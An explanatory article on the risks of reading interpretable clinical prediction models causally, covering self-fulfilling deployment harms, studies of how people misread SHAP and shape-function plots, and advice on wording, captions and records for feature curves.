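Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

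As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and all of them used to get radiotherapy. Sixty with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive that long, but only 20 with fast tumours do. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

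Calibration would change in this example, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survive. But calibration also changes when a model helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent the low blood pressure, the model appears to overestimate the risk. In a simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, then adopting it changed treatment only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference.

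Retraining can make the harm permanent. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure, and the hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients above 10%. Without the machine, these patients die, and the model retrained on their outcomes predicts a 0% chance.

Both papers recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign hospitals, wards or doctors to use the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they end. But a group of hospitals that plans to adopt a model anyway could at least choose at random which of them start first, so that the rollout provides evidence.

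### Would a black box be any safer?

Other kinds of models can have these problems too. A black box would probably learn the asthma pattern, as the neural nets of the 1990s did. If a hospital switched to one because the GA2M's asthma term looked alarming, the pattern would probably remain, but the hospital could no longer see it.

Someone who already suspects a problem with the asthma feature can test a black box by changing that column and watching the predictions, but readable curves can also reveal problems nobody suspected, like the outdated clotting measurements in Münster. The inspected EBM there sacrificed little accuracy. It had a precision-recall score of 0.119 and an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.123 and 0.665 for gradient boosting, a black-box method, with all 1,423 features.

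However, someone still has to inspect the curves. At their pace, Hegselmann and colleagues would have needed about 67 hours to inspect one for each of the 1,423 features, so they first had a program select the 80 most important. They acknowledge that this may have removed important confounders before anyone could notice them. Carriero and colleagues call the division into glass-box and black-box models a false dichotomy, because a logistic regression with hundreds of features can also be too complicated to understand.

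Seeing a pattern also doesn't show how to correct it. In the invented example from the section on the 2015 study, asthmatics die less often than other patients, but would die more often if they received intensive care as rarely as the others do. To describe that situation, the asthma term would have to change from −0.23 to about +0.60. Setting it to zero makes little more than a quarter of that change, and the plot doesn't show how large the change should be. The plot does give a hospital a reason, which a black box would not have given, to avoid using the model for decisions about asthmatics until somebody finds out how large the correction should be.

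## Reporting the plot without implying cause

People who keep using a model eventually show its plots to others who didn't build it, and even experts often misread them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who examined a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six used InterpretML's additive model and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. All 11 had a printed tutorial.

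The team had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the age curve.

| Planted fault | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Federal employees listed under three names | 1 |

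The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, the team rearranged the feature names in the importance rankings and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds thought the model was ready. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis of a feature plot, and another 7.5% could partly describe it. Participants with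 more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were warier of deploying the model.

The study measured misreading and over-trust. It did not test causal belief, because nobody asked the participants whether changing a feature would change a person's income. But their comments show how readily people explain whatever a plot contains. One participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

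People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP users read theirs. They may still over-read them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple models. People most often drew unsupported conclusions from the kinds they understood best, and those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. Shape functions were not among the four kinds, but they are similarly easy to read.

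### Whether explanations change people's advice

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested causal beliefs directly. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features, including having an advanced degree and owning an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was also given an explanation for each feature, for example: the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

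The explanations made the third group more willing to recommend that Tom change these things, but this group did not rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did. The effect on their recommendations was fairly small, and it was not significant for an advanced degree or the employment sector, which people already expected to matter.

The participants were not experts, and they read sentences instead of curves. There seems to be no published experiment on whether shape functions change causal beliefs in the same way. But people often describe a point on a curve with a sentence like "if this patient's blood pressure were 70, the predicted risk would be lower", which has the same form as the explanations about Tom.

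Explanations can also change experts' minds. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had real estate professionals estimate German apartment prices with an AI system's help. Explanations of the system's predictions changed how people weighed the information, and the change carried over to related tasks. Confirmation bias allowed mistaken beliefs to persist. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave SHAP explanations to counsellors at a public employment service. They argue that when a feature conflicts with counsellors' beliefs, counsellors focus on it at the expense of other features and give it too much causal credit.

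### Causal wording in published papers

Calvin Isch and colleagues used language models to classify 194,631 social science articles that used cross-sectional data, which describe people at a single point in time. An average of 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). According to Silicon Canals, the share stayed near 20% until 2000 and passed 60% by 2024.

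The team also ran an experiment with 1,105 readers. Causal phrasing made readers more likely to believe a finding was causal, according to *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania page about the research. The effect was weaker when the abstract clearly labelled the study design and used only the language of association.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit more closely related to feature plots, covering 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. In 42% of the papers, researchers used model explanations to draw conclusions about the data, often with phrases such as "positive/negative impact on". Conclusions about the data can be purely descriptive, so the 42% is not a count of causal claims.

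Even a descriptive conclusion can get the direction wrong. SHAP contributions and shape functions are centred on an average. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 therefore contributes −0.27, even though risk rises with age. Writing that "age has a negative impact on this patient's risk" would be badly misleading.

There seems to be no comparable audit of papers that use EBMs, but one recent EBM paper shows how causal language can enter the reporting. In *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics*, Guldogan, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to tell 25 patients with sepsis from 14 other emergency patients. The features were the levels of 19 substances in the patients' platelets (the blood cells that help form clots) and three ratios between those levels. Carnitine, which helps cells burn fat, had the most influence on the model's predictions.

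Guldogan and colleagues call the model "hypothesis-generating" and ask for validation on other patients. But they also credit it with "transparent mechanistic insights" in the abstract, and suggest in the discussion that the findings could inform "targeted therapeutic interventions". The curves only show which measurements separate the two groups of patients. Sepsis may have changed the carnitine levels rather than the reverse. Age could also explain the difference, since the sepsis patients were 55 on average and the others 44. The researchers discuss the age gap among the study's limitations, but the abstract describes the groups as age-matched, so someone who reads only the abstract would miss the problem.

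A paper's title can also make a stronger causal claim than its text. The word "determinants" in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* suggests causes, but the text calls the SHAP patterns "hypothesis-generating and model-specific".

Other papers distinguish prediction from cause. *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis* recommends using model explanations to choose which genes, proteins or pathways to investigate next. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, describes a feature with a high SHAP value as "influential for the model, not necessarily causally related to the outcome". This wording is useful because readers learn how to interpret the value as well as which interpretation to avoid.

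### Do readers ignore disclaimers?

Tešić and Hahn ran a second experiment with 271 people, some of whom also read a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. The warning made people who saw explanations less willing to recommend changes, so that they were about as willing as people who had seen only the prediction.

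So at least some readers take notice of a disclaimer. However, the conditions were favourable, because the warning had a page to itself, participants saw it again before the questions, and they answered straight away. The warning may also have removed only part of the system's influence, since participants who saw the prediction alone were more willing to recommend changes than those who had heard nothing about AI.

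Information given only once, at the start, seems to work less well. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, tutorials explained the plots, but most participants still couldn't describe the score axis. Caveats can also disappear when other people summarise a finding, as "if we assume causality" did in the press release about smoking and infant deaths. According to the University of Pennsylvania page, large language models often removed hedges and strengthened causal claims in their summaries.

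It is therefore safer to state the limitation in the same sentence as the finding and repeat it wherever someone makes a decision. A team can also test a plot by asking a few colleagues Tešić and Hahn's question, whether they would recommend changing the feature. Asking whether they understand the plot is less informative. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found that non-technical users of SHAP explanations became less sure of their understanding once someone examined it.

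### Choosing the words

A safe sentence describes either the model's prediction or a difference between groups of people. Verbs such as "increases", "reduces", "protects", "drives" and "affects" imply cause, as do the nouns "effect", "impact" and "determinant". "Is associated with" and "the model predicts" are better. "Contributes to" is fine when a feature adds to the model's score, but it is misleading when the sentence is about a disease.

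A sentence can imply a cause without using causal words. "As carnitine falls, the risk of sepsis rises" suggests that a patient's carnitine is changing, but the comparison is between different patients. "Patients with less carnitine have a higher risk of sepsis" avoids this.

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| Asthma protects pneumonia patients. | Among these inpatients, the model predicts a lower risk of death for those with asthma than for others who match on the remaining features. |
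| Reporting bugs increases renewals. | Customers who report more bugs renew more often, perhaps because they use the product more. |
| Insulin is the main driver of kidney disease. | Insulin prescriptions contribute most to the model's predictions. The model has no data on diabetes, which could explain this. |
| Smoking has no impact on kidney disease. | Smoking status adds little to the prediction when the model already has data on high blood pressure. |

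The last two rows come from the simulated hospital data of Carriero and colleagues, in which insulin has no effect on kidney disease. However, people with diabetes take insulin and are also more likely to have kidney disease. A doctor who stopped prescribing insulin because of the plot would harm patients without protecting their kidneys. Smoking does cause kidney disease in the simulation, by raising blood pressure, yet it ranked last among the four features.

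The word "important" needs the same care. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, used simulated data to show that standard measures can rank a variable as unimportant even when it is strongly correlated with the outcome and matters causally. A variable accurately described as "important to this model" may not be "an important risk factor".

A report that avoids causal verbs can still imply cause through its advice. "Low carnitine predicts sepsis, so doctors should consider supplements" makes sense only if carnitine affects the risk of sepsis. An author who suspects a cause should say so and state the assumptions. For the asthma curve, the author could write, "Extra care may explain the lower death rate, but we have no data on treatment." Banning all causal words would make it harder to state hypotheses worth testing.

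### What to print beside the curve

People copy plots into slides and emails without the surrounding text, so the most important information belongs in the figure. A histogram under the curve shows where the data are sparse. "Score" is a poor axis label because few people in the survey could explain it. "Contribution to the log-odds of death" is more precise, and an example in percentage points for a specified patient makes it easier to understand.

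The caption should also name the population, the main features held fixed, any treatment policies that may have shaped the curve, and the rival explanations. For the age curve in the pneumonia model, it might read:

> This curve shows the contribution of age to the log-odds of death in a model fitted to 9,847 adults admitted to US hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. The model holds 45 other features fixed, including heart failure and nursing-home residence. Its data do not include treatment, retirement or orders not to resuscitate, any of which could help explain the jumps at 67 and 86. Very few patients were over 95. The curve compares patients of different ages and does not show what would happen if hospitals treated older patients differently.

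In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, some cardiovascular professionals found the axis of a SHAP plot unclear until somebody explained it, and they suggested adding normal ranges. Lines for normal ranges and treatment thresholds would also help readers of shape functions. One clinician in the study approved of a plot because it matched "what I would have guessed at first glance". That is a reason to print rival explanations beside unsurprising curves too, because a false effect can look sensible, as the effect of advertising did in the subscriber simulation.

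Numbers alone may not make readers think harder. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment? (2024)* studied how people judge a word that unexpectedly predicts a favourable opinion. Quantitative evidence made them more likely to accept that the word was strongly predictive, but not significantly more likely to give a valid reason why. Showing a few example cases beside the curve could help. In the bug-report example, records of some loyal customers who reported many bugs might show that they also used the product every day.

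*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) proposes checks that a team could report with its plots. One is to repeat the explanation on, say, 1,000 resampled versions of the data and see whether the main features and their directions stay the same. This detects unstable curves but not confounding.

Another of their checks would fail a model whose main explanations depend on features without a plausible mechanism. This check could do harm, because people easily invent mechanisms, and a feature such as insulin prescriptions can be a useful predictor without having any effect on the outcome. A better check would ask for plausible reasons for the association, including non-causal ones.

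### A one-page record for a curve

A caption has little room to list unfinished checks. If someone may act on a curve, the team should keep a longer record and start it before settling on an explanation. The example below uses the carnitine curve from Guldogan and colleagues, which falls steeply and has an odd rise at the end.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Curve | Carnitine in platelets, from an EBM that predicts whether an emergency patient has sepsis |
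| Shape | About +1.0 at more than one standard deviation below average, and −0.3 to −0.5 above average. Slight rise beyond 1.5 standard deviations |
| Size | Patients with low carnitine have about four times the predicted odds of sepsis of similar patients with high carnitine |
| Data | 25 patients with sepsis and 14 without. Very few at the top of the range, so don't interpret the final rise |
| Coding and fitting | The program estimated missing values from similar patients and added about 11 artificial controls in each round of training. To do: count the missing carnitine values, and compare the curve with one fitted without artificial controls |
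| Features held fixed | 18 other substances and three ratios, but not age |
| Selection | Controls had no chronic conditions or medications known to affect platelets. To do: check whether this was also true of the sepsis patients |
| Treatment | Sepsis patients joined within two hours of the start of resuscitation. To do: check whether they received fluids or drugs before the blood sample |
| Rival explanations | Sepsis changes carnitine levels; age influences both; the controls were healthier in other ways; chance |
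| Causal claim to test | Giving carnitine to patients with septic shock lowers their 30-day deaths |
| Use for now | A reason for further research, not for treating anyone |
| Sentence to publish | "In a study of 39 emergency patients, the model gave higher sepsis scores to those with less carnitine in their platelets. Sepsis itself or differences in age could explain this." |

The model predicts whether patients have sepsis, but the causal claim is about whether they survive it. Guldogan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that carnitine supplements may help some patients with septic shock. A trial could test whether they do, regardless of the curve's shape.

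An easy next step would be to add age to the model and refit it. If the carnitine curve became much flatter, age would probably explain part of its original slope, although 39 patients are too few to be sure. If the curve stayed the same, sepsis could still be the cause of the low carnitine. To find out which came first, researchers would need blood samples from before the patients became ill.
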